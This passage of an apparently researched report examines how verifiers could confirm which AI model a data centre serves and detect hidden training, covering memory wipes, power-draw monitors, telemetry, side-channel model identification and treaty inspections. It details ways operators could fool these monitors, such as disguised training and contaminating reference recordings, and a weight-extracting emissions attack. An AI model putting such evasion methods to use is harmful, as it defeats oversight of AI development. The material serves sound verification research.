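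Both figures are extrapolations. Amodo Design timed the calculations on an older type of chip, the H200, and scaled the results up. For the disks, it filled one one-terabyte drive, which took about an hour and 35 minutes because the drive slowed sharply after the first 12 gibibytes. Filling fifteen such drives one after another would take about a day. Writing to all of them at once might be much quicker, but Amodo Design hasn't tried it. The complete procedure has run only on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, where it erased more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of working memory and all of an attached disk. Amodo Design also corrected its first published times, which had left out part of the security requirement.

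The amount of memory that the wipe misses is less certain. Amodo Design expects to get it below one gibibyte with a minimal operating system. But disks contain spare storage that the computer can't normally address, and an operator that rewrote a disk's internal software might hide data there. A reader of Amodo Design's inventory put the total at about 110 terabytes for a full GB200 rack, enough for 110 copies of M. That estimate may be wrong, because it multiplies a figure that seems to apply to single devices. Keeping disks out of the racks would avoid both the hidden storage and the day-long wipe, and Amodo Design plans to study such layouts. Network switches also have memory. The verifier must also make sure that the operator can't store a hidden model in one machine while wiping another.

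A 43-minute wipe once a day would take up 3 percent of the example operator's serving time. Between wipes, up to 864 gigabytes could enter a rack at 10 megabytes a second, so the operator couldn't bring in another full-sized model before the next wipe. But it could bring in the 100-gigabyte substitute in under three hours and use it for the rest of the day. Wiping every few minutes would prevent that, but it is impossible when each wipe takes 43 minutes.

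### Bounding each piece of work

The verifier could also use replay to rule out training, by examining the program behind each sampled result. But an operator could disguise training code, and the verifier would have to recognise unpublished training methods. Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can correctly decide what every program does. An agreement could make disguise harder by allowing only a simple programming language, or it could allow only programs and weights on an approved list. The list makes checking easy, but somebody has to approve the files, so the operator may have to reveal its inference code.

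Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, propose a rule that doesn't require anyone to read the code. The operator commits to a fixed file that contains the weights and the inference program. It then has to divide all the traffic into pairs of inputs and outputs that meet three conditions:

- the input is smaller than an agreed size;
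- the output is smaller than an agreed size;
- computing the output from the input and the fixed file takes no more than an agreed amount of computation.

They call such work compartmentalized. Ordinary inference easily meets the conditions, because even a million-token prompt is only about two megabytes. Training on a trillion tokens needs a million times as much input, and current training runs use 30 to 100 trillion tokens.

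An operator might split the training into pieces that each use only a million tokens. Every piece would need the model's current state as part of its input, because the weights have changed since the operator committed to the fixed file. For a model of M's size, the state takes up about 10 terabytes, with two bytes per weight for the weights themselves and eight per weight for the running averages that training software usually keeps. That is five million times the size of the prompt. Even the 27-gigabyte summaries used in low-communication training would be more than 13,000 times larger than a two-megabyte limit allows.

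With margins this large, the limits don't have to be precise. Reuter and colleagues argue that a data centre couldn't pass their checks while carrying out a frontier training run, even with algorithms designed for the purpose. But light fine-tuning could perhaps pass, because a very small adapter might fit into a permitted input. The operator also needs to replace the fixed file whenever it releases a new model, and each replacement could bring in the results of hidden training. An agreement would have to limit how often the operator replaces the file or require an explanation of where the new weights came from.

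The verifier needs to check only sizes, computing time and hashes, so the replay can run on the operator's own machines. But any fixed file will pass, so an operator that committed to a stolen or banned model and served it normally would satisfy all three conditions.

### Which methods identify the model

| Method | Effect on hidden training | Evidence about which model ran |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway with replay | Catches results that leave the building | Strong for sampled answers, if the replay uses the committed weights |
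| Comparing work with capacity | Leaves room for whatever fits in the error | None beyond what replay of the declared work provides |
| Bandwidth limits | Perhaps a tenfold slowdown | None |
| Memory wipes | Erase hidden progress | Only that M was in memory after a reload from the approved store |
| Bounded work | Should rule out frontier-scale runs | None, unless the agreement says which file the operator must commit to |

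A verifier who wants to know which model is running therefore needs taps and replay, plus the other methods to guard against work that never crosses a tap. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a system of this kind for rival states. Its records would identify every forward pass (one run through the model's layers), the hardware it ran on and when it ran. The operator could also commit to a summary of the model's internal activity, to distinguish models that happen to choose the same tokens.

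Cankaya argues that totals, such as the share of computing that goes to training, reveal too little to enforce most rules states might want. A total can't show whether the operator served an unapproved model or used an approved one for a banned purpose. Recording every forward pass is much more ambitious, and Cankaya asks whether it is too ambitious. To be acceptable, the retrofit would have to cost less than 10 percent as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent.

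### Plan A and the case against relying on it

The best-known scheme built from these parts is Plan A, from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States makes only good choices in the scenario, while other countries act as they naturally would, which includes trying to thwart it. The verification therefore has to work even when governments want to cheat.

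*Executive summary* outlines Plan A, in which each country declares its computing infrastructure and the world pauses new training runs until after a long period of negotiation. The pause would probably use inference-only verification, which checks that monitored chips do nothing except run permitted models. The scheme would remove the fast network between racks, limit the remaining bandwidth, wipe memory, and tap and replay the traffic against a list of approved weights and code. Plan A's purpose is to pause training, but checking against this list would also identify models.

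Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into inference-only verification. An alternative is to verify training, for example by checking that a run stays below an agreed amount of computation. Lui accepts that this is arguably harder, but it would let some training continue, whereas inference-only verification supports a pause. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that cryptographic proofs could be used to verify training. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, reports that only a small group of engineers works on verification technology, which makes the choice of priorities more important.

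Plan A's defenders can reply that it includes verified training at a later stage. The plan's reasoning, given in *Executive summary*, is that a permanent pause would probably collapse within years or decades, and that the longer it lasted, the greater the risk that a secret project would succeed. But this reply also supports Lui. If the pause is likely to be short, tools for verifying training have to be ready when it ends, so somebody has to develop them alongside the inference tools.

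A more practical defence is that inference verification would allow data centres to switch back on after a treaty to stop training. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, judges that none of the tools is ready to deploy. A treaty today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and sending in inspectors. Much of the equipment for verifying inference might also be used to verify training. Cankaya's taps and commitments record whatever work the operator does, and the parties could change the rules for judging it without replacing the hardware. Verifying training would still demand more of the equipment, because the racks have to exchange gradients and the taps would have to cover the fast network between them.

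Lui's objection is weaker against the example operator, which says that its cluster serves M and nothing else. Any training there would make that claim false, so inference-only verification tests exactly what the operator has promised. But if the operator wanted to train M's successor openly on some of the same racks, it would have to lift the bandwidth limits on them, and the verifier would need other evidence that those racks were doing only the declared training.

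## Power draw and other physical signals

Sensors outside the chips can provide some of that evidence, and the operator's software can't rewrite their readings. A chip turns electricity into heat, and its changing currents produce magnetic fields and radio waves. A verifier can clamp a sensor around a power cable, place an antenna or a thermal camera beside a rack, or measure the size and timing of encrypted messages on a network cable.

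Sensors closer to the chips record more detail. A coil around one chip's supply cable can take millions of readings a second. A meter on the building's supply might take ten, and it records only the total for all the chips. An observer outside the site can learn even less. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 10,000 high-end chips draw about 10 megawatts, which looks like the load of any other large electricity user. The distinctive traffic between training machines stays on the internal network.

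### Why training and inference look different

A training step starts with a forward pass, as inference does. The backward pass then calculates how each weight should change, and the optimizer update applies the changes. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the optimizer update stands out most. The current dips briefly during this phase, probably because the chip is waiting for its memory.

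Researchers clamped a probe around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. But the inference traces covered only the processing of input text, and a real server also spends much of its time generating text. Disguising the training slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. The classifier still caught most disguises at least 99 percent of the time, but it caught the hardest one only 48 to 88 percent of the time until the researchers added a rule that looks for a dip in the trace.

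In a large training run, all the chips compute together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the power draw of the whole building rises and falls in step with this cycle. Inference has no shared rhythm, because requests arrive at random and each server works through its own batch.

The rhythm of training drifts as chips overheat or slow down. In the simulations mentioned earlier, Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a method from sonar that follows a tone as its pitch changes. With two readings a second, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, at a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The best disguise didn't slow the chips, but in small-scale tests the operator needed 93 to 267 percent more computation to get an equally good model.

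However, the hidden run in those simulations used 90 percent of the cluster's peak power, whereas the example operator's undeclared successor uses 4 percent of the chips. The simulations also treated several small training runs, which together used 5 percent of peak power, as innocent background activity. A detector tuned this way would probably miss the successor, so the verifier would need meters on individual racks or chips.

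### Measuring the amount of computation

Training on a text also takes about three times as much energy as reading it, because training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass (Rahman and Tajdari, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026). A verifier who knew from the taps how much text the cluster had processed could look for energy use that the declared work doesn't explain.

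The difficulty is that the same work can use different amounts of energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show that the energy per operation depends on the numbers being multiplied, their precision and the chip's voltage. The operator controls all three. Leaving out changes in cooling and other overheads, the most work it can hide is

(highest energy the declared work could use − energy it did use) ÷ energy per hidden operation

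Suppose the operator declares 100 units of work, each of which could legitimately use between 1 and 1.4 joules. The verifier has to accept any total up to 140 joules. If the operator does the declared work with 100 joules, it can use the other 40 for hidden work, which is enough for 50 units at 0.8 joules each.

The researchers calculated that a power reading from an Nvidia A100 could fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format. This is a worst case, but a schedule they designed to match the expected energy hid work equal to at least 41 percent of declared capacity. The limit fell to 5.9 percent under the strictest conditions they considered, which include letting the verifier rerun the declared work at the chip's observed settings. In the example cluster, 5.9 percent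 would still be enough to hide the successor.

### Learning only the permitted work

A classifier may miss a disguise that its designers did not anticipate. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested an approach that needs recordings only of permitted work and treats everything else as suspicious. A coil around the supply cable of one H200 recorded 23.4 hours of current at about 200,000 readings a second. During that time the chip did permitted work (reading prompts, writing answers or idling), undisguised training, several kinds of disguised training, and non-AI calculations.

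Kimpson's software divided the recordings into five-second windows and described each with 25 numbers, such as how strongly the current repeats and how its variation is spread across frequencies. It then fitted an isolation forest to the permitted windows only. This method repeatedly splits the data at random. Unusual windows take fewer splits to separate from the rest, so the number of splits gives a score for how unusual a window is.

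The threshold was set so that only 5 percent of the windows in a second set of permitted recordings scored above it. The monitor checked a new, overlapping window every second and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

The fitted model flagged at least 99.9 percent of windows of prohibited training, although it had never been given an example of such training. On a separate test day, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted serving. Kimpson's count includes 47 episodes in which an alarm was already on when the training began. The shortest episode lasted about five seconds, and the median detection delay was three seconds. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

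An alarm shows only that the chip did something unlike the reference recordings. Non-AI calculations, for example, kept the monitor in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. The margin was also thin, with a lowest score of 0.658 in the best-disguised run against a threshold of 0.629. Different calibration recordings could plausibly have raised that threshold to 0.641. The disguises weren't adapted to the detector, and the model had 168 million weights, while M has about 6,000 times as many.

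### The same alarm rate on 100,000 chips

If one alarm in 8.8 hours held independently for every chip in the example cluster, the verifier would receive

100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,400 alarms an hour

or about 270,000 a day from an honest operator. The true number could be very different. The one alarm came during 8.35 hours of idling, and the test day included only 28.5 minutes of permitted serving. No alarms in 28.5 minutes is still compatible with a rate of up to 6.3 an hour for a busy chip, which would mean 630,000 an hour across the cluster. It is also compatible with a rate near zero.

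The verifier could pool the alarms, because training a large model takes many chips and lasts for weeks. Suppose each false alarm lasts ten seconds and the verifier investigates only when at least three of a server's eight chips have active alarms at once. Independent false alarms would then trigger about one investigation every two days across the whole cluster. The successor should set off the alarms on all eight chips in each of its 500 servers.

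In practice, false alarms probably wouldn't be independent. A software update or an unusual mix of requests could change the current in thousands of chips at once, and pooling can't remove an error that the chips share. Kimpson's recordings come from one chip, so they don't show how common such errors would be. An operator that knew the rule could also train on only two chips per server, although it would then have to connect 2,000 servers instead of 500.

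### Corrupting the reference recording

The operator's own chip produces the reference, so a dishonest operator can secretly train while the verifier records it. The recording that set Kimpson's threshold had 340 five-second windows, or about 28 minutes. Adding 90 seconds of training (18 windows) raised the threshold so far that the monitor missed the best-disguised run completely.

This happens because the threshold is the score that 5 percent of the recording exceeds. Once training makes up 5 percent of the recording, the threshold falls among the training scores. Permitted work then sets off fewer alarms, so the monitor seems to be working well. Running some open training as a test would not expose the problem either, because the monitor still flagged more than 99 percent of open training.

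Training can also contaminate the recordings used to fit the monitor's model. When training made up 7 percent of those recordings, the monitor missed an ordinary fine-tuning run entirely.

An honest mistake can have the same effect. When Kimpson left idling out of the recordings used for fitting but kept it in those used to set the threshold, the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of all the reference recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the idle time, which any verifier would notice.

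Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recording and test the monitor with disguised training that closely resembles permitted work. The recording should also cover several days, since a monitor based on a short recording from one session flagged 29 percent of honest answer-writing on other days. But a witness can't see what a chip is computing, so the verifier might have to replay everything the chip produced during the recording, or control the software.

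The verifier could instead make the reference on its own chips, as Baker and colleagues propose, but that reference might not apply to the operator's chips. Classifiers have a similar problem. Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their data, and the version trained to resist disguises labelled every window of honest prompt-reading as training.

### Can a physical signal name a model?

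Every AI workload in Kimpson's experiment used models with the same architecture, so the experiment doesn't show whether the monitor would detect an operator serving something other than M. Other researchers have tried to identify models directly, mostly to show how an attacker could steal their designs. An early example, *CNN Architecture Extraction on Edge GPU*, examined the emissions of 15 image-recognition architectures on a small Nvidia computer.

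*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) used two minutes of power and temperature readings from a data-centre chip to sort eight language models into four families, with an average accuracy of 89 percent. Half of the models were from the T5 family, so always guessing T5 would have scored 50 percent. The readings also distinguished the four sizes of T5 perfectly.

*PAGE404* (2026) uses software rather than an external sensor to identify models from a burst of memory activity as they load. A classifier trained on one provider's machine identified the correct model out of 20 on another provider's machine 72 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for guessing.

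In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) worked out the types and sizes of a model's layers without a list of candidate models. A chip's clocks and voltage regulators emit radio signals that grow stronger and weaker as each layer uses the memory, and the researchers picked these up with an antenna up to 6 metres away. They tested single computers with consumer graphics chips, and the method would be much harder to use in a hall full of chips transmitting at once.

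Even encrypted network traffic can reveal which model produced it, because models differ in how fast they stream their answers and how long those answers are. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) sent the same 60 prompts to ten models, 100 times each. They identified the model from the size and timing of the packets with 97.7 percent accuracy.

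| Study | Signal | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | Power and temperature readings | 8 models in 4 families | Right family 89% of the time |
| *PAGE404* | Memory activity during loading | 20 models | 72% on another provider's machine |
| Xiao and colleagues | Radio emissions | No fixed list | 97.6% accuracy on layers, 94.0% on their settings |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | Encrypted traffic | 10 models | 97.7% |

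Like LLMmap, a method that chooses from a fixed list can't name a model outside it, such as the example operator's successor.

Telling apart two sets of weights with the same architecture is much harder. The architecture determines which matrices the chip multiplies, in what order, and how much data it fetches from memory, so the chip performs almost the same sequence of operations for both models, only with different numbers. Those numbers affect the power draw slightly, because switching a transistor takes energy, but the chip handles so many at once that most of the effect averages out.

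Light fine-tuning changes a model's weights only a little, so a copy of M fine-tuned to remove its safeguards would probably look the same as M on a power meter. A much smaller substitute should be easier to notice, because it fetches less data for every token.

The traffic study is a partial exception, since two of its ten models were versions of Qwen3-14B. Even if all the errors had involved one of these versions, the method would have recognised it 77 percent of the time. It could probably tell the two apart because they write answers of different lengths, which is a difference in behaviour rather than in the chip's activity. The gateway described earlier would remove much of the timing information, but a verifier with access to the gateway's hashes and replay has better evidence.

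A chip's electromagnetic emissions can leak the model's weights to a sensor that is close enough. *Kraken* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker guesses a weight, predicts how the emissions should vary with different inputs, and keeps the guess that best matches the measurements. The signals are clearest when the probe is right next to the chip, although the paper also explores measurements from a metre away.

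Someone might therefore also use a sensor that could confirm M's weights to steal them, so the operator would have good reason to refuse it. Detecting training takes much less detail. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept one in every 256 readings, their classifier's accuracy fell only from about 97 to 95 percent. An agreement could therefore require a filter that removes the faster signals before they reach the verifier.

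### Telemetry and who controls it

Chips also report their own power draw, temperature, clock speed and memory use. A cloud provider can collect these readings, called telemetry, without looking at a customer's data or weights. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings a second to decide whether a chip was training a model. Their classifier was 98.2 percent accurate over 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. When it had not trained on the hardest kinds of disguised training, it caught between 43 and 87 percent of them. It also wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the time windows in which a chip was not training a model. At that rate, about 3,000 of the example cluster's chips would be wrongly flagged at any moment.

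This arrangement suits a provider that wants to know what its customers are doing. The provider controls the machine and the software that reads the sensors, so a customer who only rents the chips can't alter the readings. In the example data centre, the operator controls both, so it could invent the readings or replay some from a day of honest serving.

Rahman and Tajdari therefore say that the hardware would have to protect the readings from tampering, sign them before sending them, and attest to the monitoring software. This again raises the problem of trusting chips that the operator physically holds. Telemetry can also conflict with confidential computing. When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported that power readings reveal a model's design, Nvidia replied that customers should turn off telemetry for security-sensitive uses, including confidential computing.

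A 2026 proposal for open telemetry calls for publicly funded clusters to publish these readings, labelled with the work that produced them. It suggests starting with Alps, a Swiss cluster with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, where researchers develop the open model Apertus. This would provide data from real training at that scale, whereas Kimpson measured one chip and the results for whole buildings come from simulations.

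Each operator would still collect and label its own readings, so the archive could help researchers build better tests but couldn't be used to detect an operator that lied. The proposal's author accepts that a voluntary scheme would mostly attract operators that nobody is worried about, and that a company might cite its participation to avoid stricter checks.

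## Inspecting a declared data centre in another country

Someone has to install, seal and check the sensors, taps and enclosures described so far, in a building that the operator controls. When that building is in another country, inspectors need permission from its government, the host, to enter. Suppose the example cluster is in a rival state. Governments have not agreed on a procedure for such a visit, but researchers' treaty proposals and nuclear inspection practice provide most of the steps.

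| Step | What the inspector learns about the model | What the host can withhold | What can change before the next visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The operator's claim and the hash of M | Everything behind the hash | The file in use, within seconds |
| Check of the building | Nothing | Rooms it calls unrelated | Cabling, within days |
| Chip inventory | Nothing, but it limits how much work could be hidden | Chips in areas that nobody inspects | Chips, within hours |
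| Seals and cameras | Whether the taps and sensors stayed in place | Views of screens and staff | All the software, without breaking a seal |
| Draw by lot | Which records M has to explain | Little, if the commitments came first | Nothing already committed |
| Replay in a joint facility | Whether the sampled answers came from M | Records it says it has lost | The model that gives the next answers |
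| Agreed report | Totals of matches, mismatches and missing records | Details it considers secret | Each side's account of an ambiguous result |
| Follow-up | Sometimes the cause of a mismatch | Entry, or staff to interview | Anything on the machines that nobody recorded |

Only the replay identifies M. The other steps help show that the records are complete and that nobody has tampered with the devices that made them.

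### The declaration and the building

The operator's declaration lists the site's halls, power supply, network links and chips, and includes the commitment to M's weights and the rest of the model specification. Belfield (2024) suggests in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the largest data centres should also send auditors regular, anonymised usage reports. Inspectors could compare those reports with what they find on site.

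The inspectors first compare the building with its plans. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this at nuclear plants, preferably during construction, while the walls and cable ducts are still open. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) adapts the practice to data centres, where an operator might keep chips in a secret room or in an area that supposedly contains none.

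Inspectors can use the power supply as a rough cross-check. At about a kilowatt per chip, the declared cluster draws 100 megawatts, and a hidden hall with another 4,000 chips would add only four megawatts. Data centres install spare transformers and cooling in case some fail, so the extra four megawatts could easily go unnoticed. Tracing the cables is more exact, because every fibre that leaves the halls has to pass through one of the verifier's gateways.

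The host country may put part of the site off limits, perhaps because its army uses that part. The inspectors could accept this if they can confirm from outside that no data cable connects the closed area to the declared halls and that the closed area's power supply is too small to run many chips.

### Counting the chips

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests giving every AI chip a unique identifier, which inspectors would compare with the declared inventory. The example cluster has about 1,560 racks. If checking a rack took ten minutes, ten inspectors would need 26 hours, or three to four working days.

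If an inspection takes several days, the operator could move chips while it is under way. Baker (2023) warns that chips might be moved out of a hall to an area that the inspectors won't visit again, and proposes video surveillance and searches of whatever leaves the site. An operator that had sent some declared chips elsewhere might try to hide their absence by showing the inspectors other chips twice. Unique identifiers would expose this, provided that nobody could forge them.

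The operator could also claim that missing chips had just been shipped out. To prevent this, Baker suggests that data centres hold chips for a minimum period between receiving and shipping them. The IAEA uses similar "mailbox declarations", in which a plant records stock changes on a fixed schedule, before it knows when inspectors will arrive, and can't alter the entries later.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* also proposes that inspectors read the chips' activity logs, but it lists doctored logs and concealed hardware among the ways to evade an inspection. A log stored on the operator's machines is therefore weaker evidence than a hash the verifier has held since the work took place.

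### Seals, cameras and repairs

Seals and cameras protect the equipment after the inspectors leave. Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring the entrances jointly so that nobody can move chips in or out unseen. They consider this highly feasible in under two years. They think inspectors would more likely install their own cameras than rely on the operator's. The cameras would point at the chips and so avoid recording most screens and conversations.

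*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty whose article on chip use provides for continuous verification at declared clusters by resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. A precedent given in the draft's commentary is that US meat producers can't slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site.

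The same commentary puts the number of seals at the world's nuclear facilities at more than 23,000. Putting one seal on each server in the example cluster would take 12,500, over half that number for a single site. Technicians would also constantly have to break seals to make repairs. The cluster would have about 48 faults a day at the failure rate that Cankaya and colleagues assumed for their gateway. If a quarter of those required opening a server, someone would have to witness about 4,400 repairs a year and reseal the server after each one.

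Sealing whole racks would cut the number of seals to about 1,560 but wouldn't reduce the number of repairs. A site of this size therefore seems to need resident inspectors. Keeping two on duty around the clock takes about 2,190 eight-hour shifts a year, not counting anyone who analyses the results.

An intact seal does not show that the software is unchanged, because the operator could replace M on every server over the network without breaking any of the 12,500 seals. The seals protect the taps, which would record the new model's traffic.

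### Choosing racks and records by lot

The host and the inspectors use a joint lottery to pick the racks and records to inspect, generating a random number together as the gateway devices do. This prevents either side from controlling the choice. The host would show the racks that run M, and the inspectors could pick conversations or equipment that their intelligence service wanted to see.

The successor model's 500 servers fill about 63 racks. Drawing 71 racks at random gives a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. But finding one helps only if it still holds evidence of what its servers have been doing. A server can overwrite its chip memory in less than a second and reload M over a 400-gigabit link in about 20 seconds, so an inspector who walks over from the next hall would find M loaded.

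Under the 1987 treaty that banned US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, inspectors gave at least 16 hours' notice before they arrived in the country, and the host still couldn't easily hide a missile base. A data centre operator could change the model in that time, so inspectors should use the randomly drawn racks to check things that take longer to change, such as cables, seals, sensors and the chips themselves. They can use the randomly drawn records to check the model, because the operator has already committed to those records.

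### The joint facility and the agreed report

The chosen records go to the replay facility described earlier. Harack and colleagues describe one scheme with two main parts: narrow-purpose verification hardware inside the declared data centres, and a separate data centre that both sides have verified, where computations can run without exposing private data.

The host can still claim that a record is missing because a disk failed. An agreement has to allow for some genuine losses, but a generous allowance would let the operator hide falsified records. Suppose that the operator has falsified 0.1 percent of its records and the lottery picks 3,200, of which about three will be false on average. If the agreement excuses up to five missing records per draw, the operator can report every false one as lost and avoid detection 89 percent of the time. Keeping duplicates of the records would make genuine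 losses rare enough to allow a much stricter limit.

The final report can be short. It might state that the lottery picked 3,200 records, of which 3,199 matched and one was missing, and list any broken seals. Both sides sign it, and each can attach an objection. The host would want to review the report before it leaves the building, but it shouldn't be able to delete a mismatch by declaring it secret. The report should also record any refusal to supply data as a separate entry, because an incomplete check doesn't show whether the operator complied.

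A mismatch leads to the graded responses described earlier. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* also covers challenge inspections, which a state can demand at short notice when it suspects a violation. The treaty banning chemical weapons has allowed them since 1997, but no member requested one in its first 25 years, probably because a request amounts to a public accusation. Routine inspections assigned at random avoid this problem because honest operators can expect to be picked too.

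A delay in letting inspectors in matters less for checking records than for checking machines. While diplomats argue about access, the operator can wipe every server, but it can't change hashes that the verifier already holds.

### What nuclear inspections show

IAEA inspectors account for nuclear material much as an auditor accounts for money. They measure what enters a plant, what leaves and what remains, and ask the operator to explain any difference. They rely on seals and cameras between visits. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and aims to detect the loss of that amount within about a month if the material is ready for use in one.

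Nuclear inspections work because plutonium can't be copied, takes time to turn into a weapon, and leaves traces. In 1992, the IAEA used samples from North Korea to reconstruct years of past activity and found that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared.

The host country first has to let inspectors in. For about forty years, the Soviet Union refused to do so on terms acceptable to the United States. In 1946 it rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. In talks on a nuclear test ban in the early 1960s, it offered at most three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. The two sides settled for a 1963 treaty that left underground tests legal. The missile limits of 1972 relied on satellites for verification. The Soviet Union finally accepted extensive on-site inspection in the 1987 missile treaty, which let American inspectors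 live beside a Soviet missile factory.

Harack and colleagues credit new approaches to verifying missiles with making the 1987 treaty possible. The change of leadership in Moscow probably mattered at least as much, since inspectors had been able to count missiles long before 1987, and good technology doesn't help if the host still sees every inspector as a spy. While Moscow refused inspections, governments could at least limit things that satellites could count. An agreement about M has no such fallback, because a satellite can photograph a data centre's cooling units but can't identify the model inside.

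Inspectors can also lose access. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia to each carry out 18 inspections a year to count warheads and check that weapons had been converted or destroyed. The inspections stopped at the start of the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

### Confirming a warhead without seeing its design

Nuclear scientists have also worked on a problem similar to the operator's. An inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead, but a detailed measurement of its radiation would reveal how to build one. An information barrier is a closed box containing the detector and a simple computer, which analyses the measurement and shows only a green or red light.

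The box can check attributes, such as whether the object contains more than an agreed mass of weapons-grade plutonium, or it can compare the object's radiation with a stored template from a warhead of the declared type. The template method identifies the type more precisely, but it needs a reference warhead that the inspectors believe is genuine. Taking one from a randomly chosen missile helps, because the host is unlikely to have armed its missiles with fakes.

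A sealed replay facility acts as an information barrier for weights. It uses M's committed file as the template and reports whether the sampled answers match it. This is easier than checking a warhead in one respect, because a hash is exact and radiation readings are noisy. Inspectors still need to establish that the template is the right one, since the hash shows only that the operator committed to some file. If the agreement concerns a model that passed certain tests, the testers have to record the hash of the file they tested.

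In both fields, the inspector also has to believe that the box gives true measurements, and the host has to believe that it doesn't leak secrets. The United States and Russia had been inspecting each other's missile sites for about eight years when they began working on such systems with the IAEA in 1996. They worked on them until 2002 and demonstrated prototypes, but never put them into routine use. A replay facility contains far more complicated electronics than a radiation detector, so this trust may be harder to establish.

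### Where the comparison with weights fails

Inspectors can detect a missing warhead by checking the inventory, but copying M leaves nothing missing. An operator can also replace M for an afternoon and then restore it. Inspectors can't account for M by quantity, as they do for plutonium, because a single copy on a hand-sized disk is enough to run it anywhere. A wiped chip also keeps no traces of its past work, unlike the North Korean samples.

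The difference in speed makes occasional visits nearly useless on their own. If inspectors came for 18 days a year, as often as New START allowed, they would be present 5 percent of the time. An operator could run M on those days and another model on the remaining 347. The taps therefore have to record continuously, and the inspectors' main task is to check that the recording never stopped.

The comparison holds better for chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count and that take months to make. Belfield notes that each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. Belfield proposes using this concentration as an incentive, by letting only countries that accept safeguards import the most advanced chips.

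### Checks that already take place abroad

The closest existing practice is the end-use check. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, sends officers to foreign companies to see whether American goods are where they should be. According to its *Annual Report to Congress*, BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, 1,786 of them after shipment. Export control officers stationed abroad carried out about 88 percent of the checks.

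Only 11 of these officers were posted abroad in 2025, according to Congress.wiki's (2025) summary of a bill that would place at least 20 at US embassies and consulates. If those 11 did 88 percent of the year's checks, each did about 147, or roughly three a week. Keeping two inspectors at one data centre around the clock, as described above, would take up nearly all of the 11 officers' working time.

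The enforcement arm of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had grown to 247 positions, and BIS requested money for almost 200 more special agents and 18 export control officers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025). The bureau's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) sought $239 million for defence-related work, about twice the 2024 figure.

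In the 2024 fiscal year, BIS selected 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for on-site checks after shipment, or about one in 10,300, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). BIS picks high-risk shipments, so each check should find more violations than a random one would. Because the selection isn't random, the results don't show how common violations are.

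The auditors examined all 642 checks selected from 2020 to 2024 and found 99 still open in the tracking system. Officers had never carried out 23 of them. Most of the other 76 had taken place, but staff hadn't rated the results or submitted them for closure on time, and half of those had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, staff had failed to add the Chinese parties to a watch list. The tracking system can't alert anyone to an overdue check, and managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. In an earlier report on end-use checks for Russia and Belarus, the auditors also found that supervisors did not consistently enforce follow-up (Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, 2026).

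A treaty inspectorate could fail in the same way, through lack of follow-up. The example cluster would produce thousands of seal reports a year, and someone would have to investigate each unexplained one.

An officer rates a check as favourable, unfavourable or unverified. "Unverified" covers companies that refuse to cooperate, restrict access or can't be found. American officers can't force their way into a foreign building, but BIS can afterwards put the company on a watch list, scrutinise or refuse later licences, and open an investigation. The threat of these measures works only while the company still wants American goods.

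The officer checks whether the goods are accounted for and being used as intended. For an AI server, that could mean finding the right machine in the right building and asking what it does. The procedure the auditors describe has no step for recording or recomputing a workload, so a favourable rating is no evidence of which model the server runs.

### Conditions on American chips overseas

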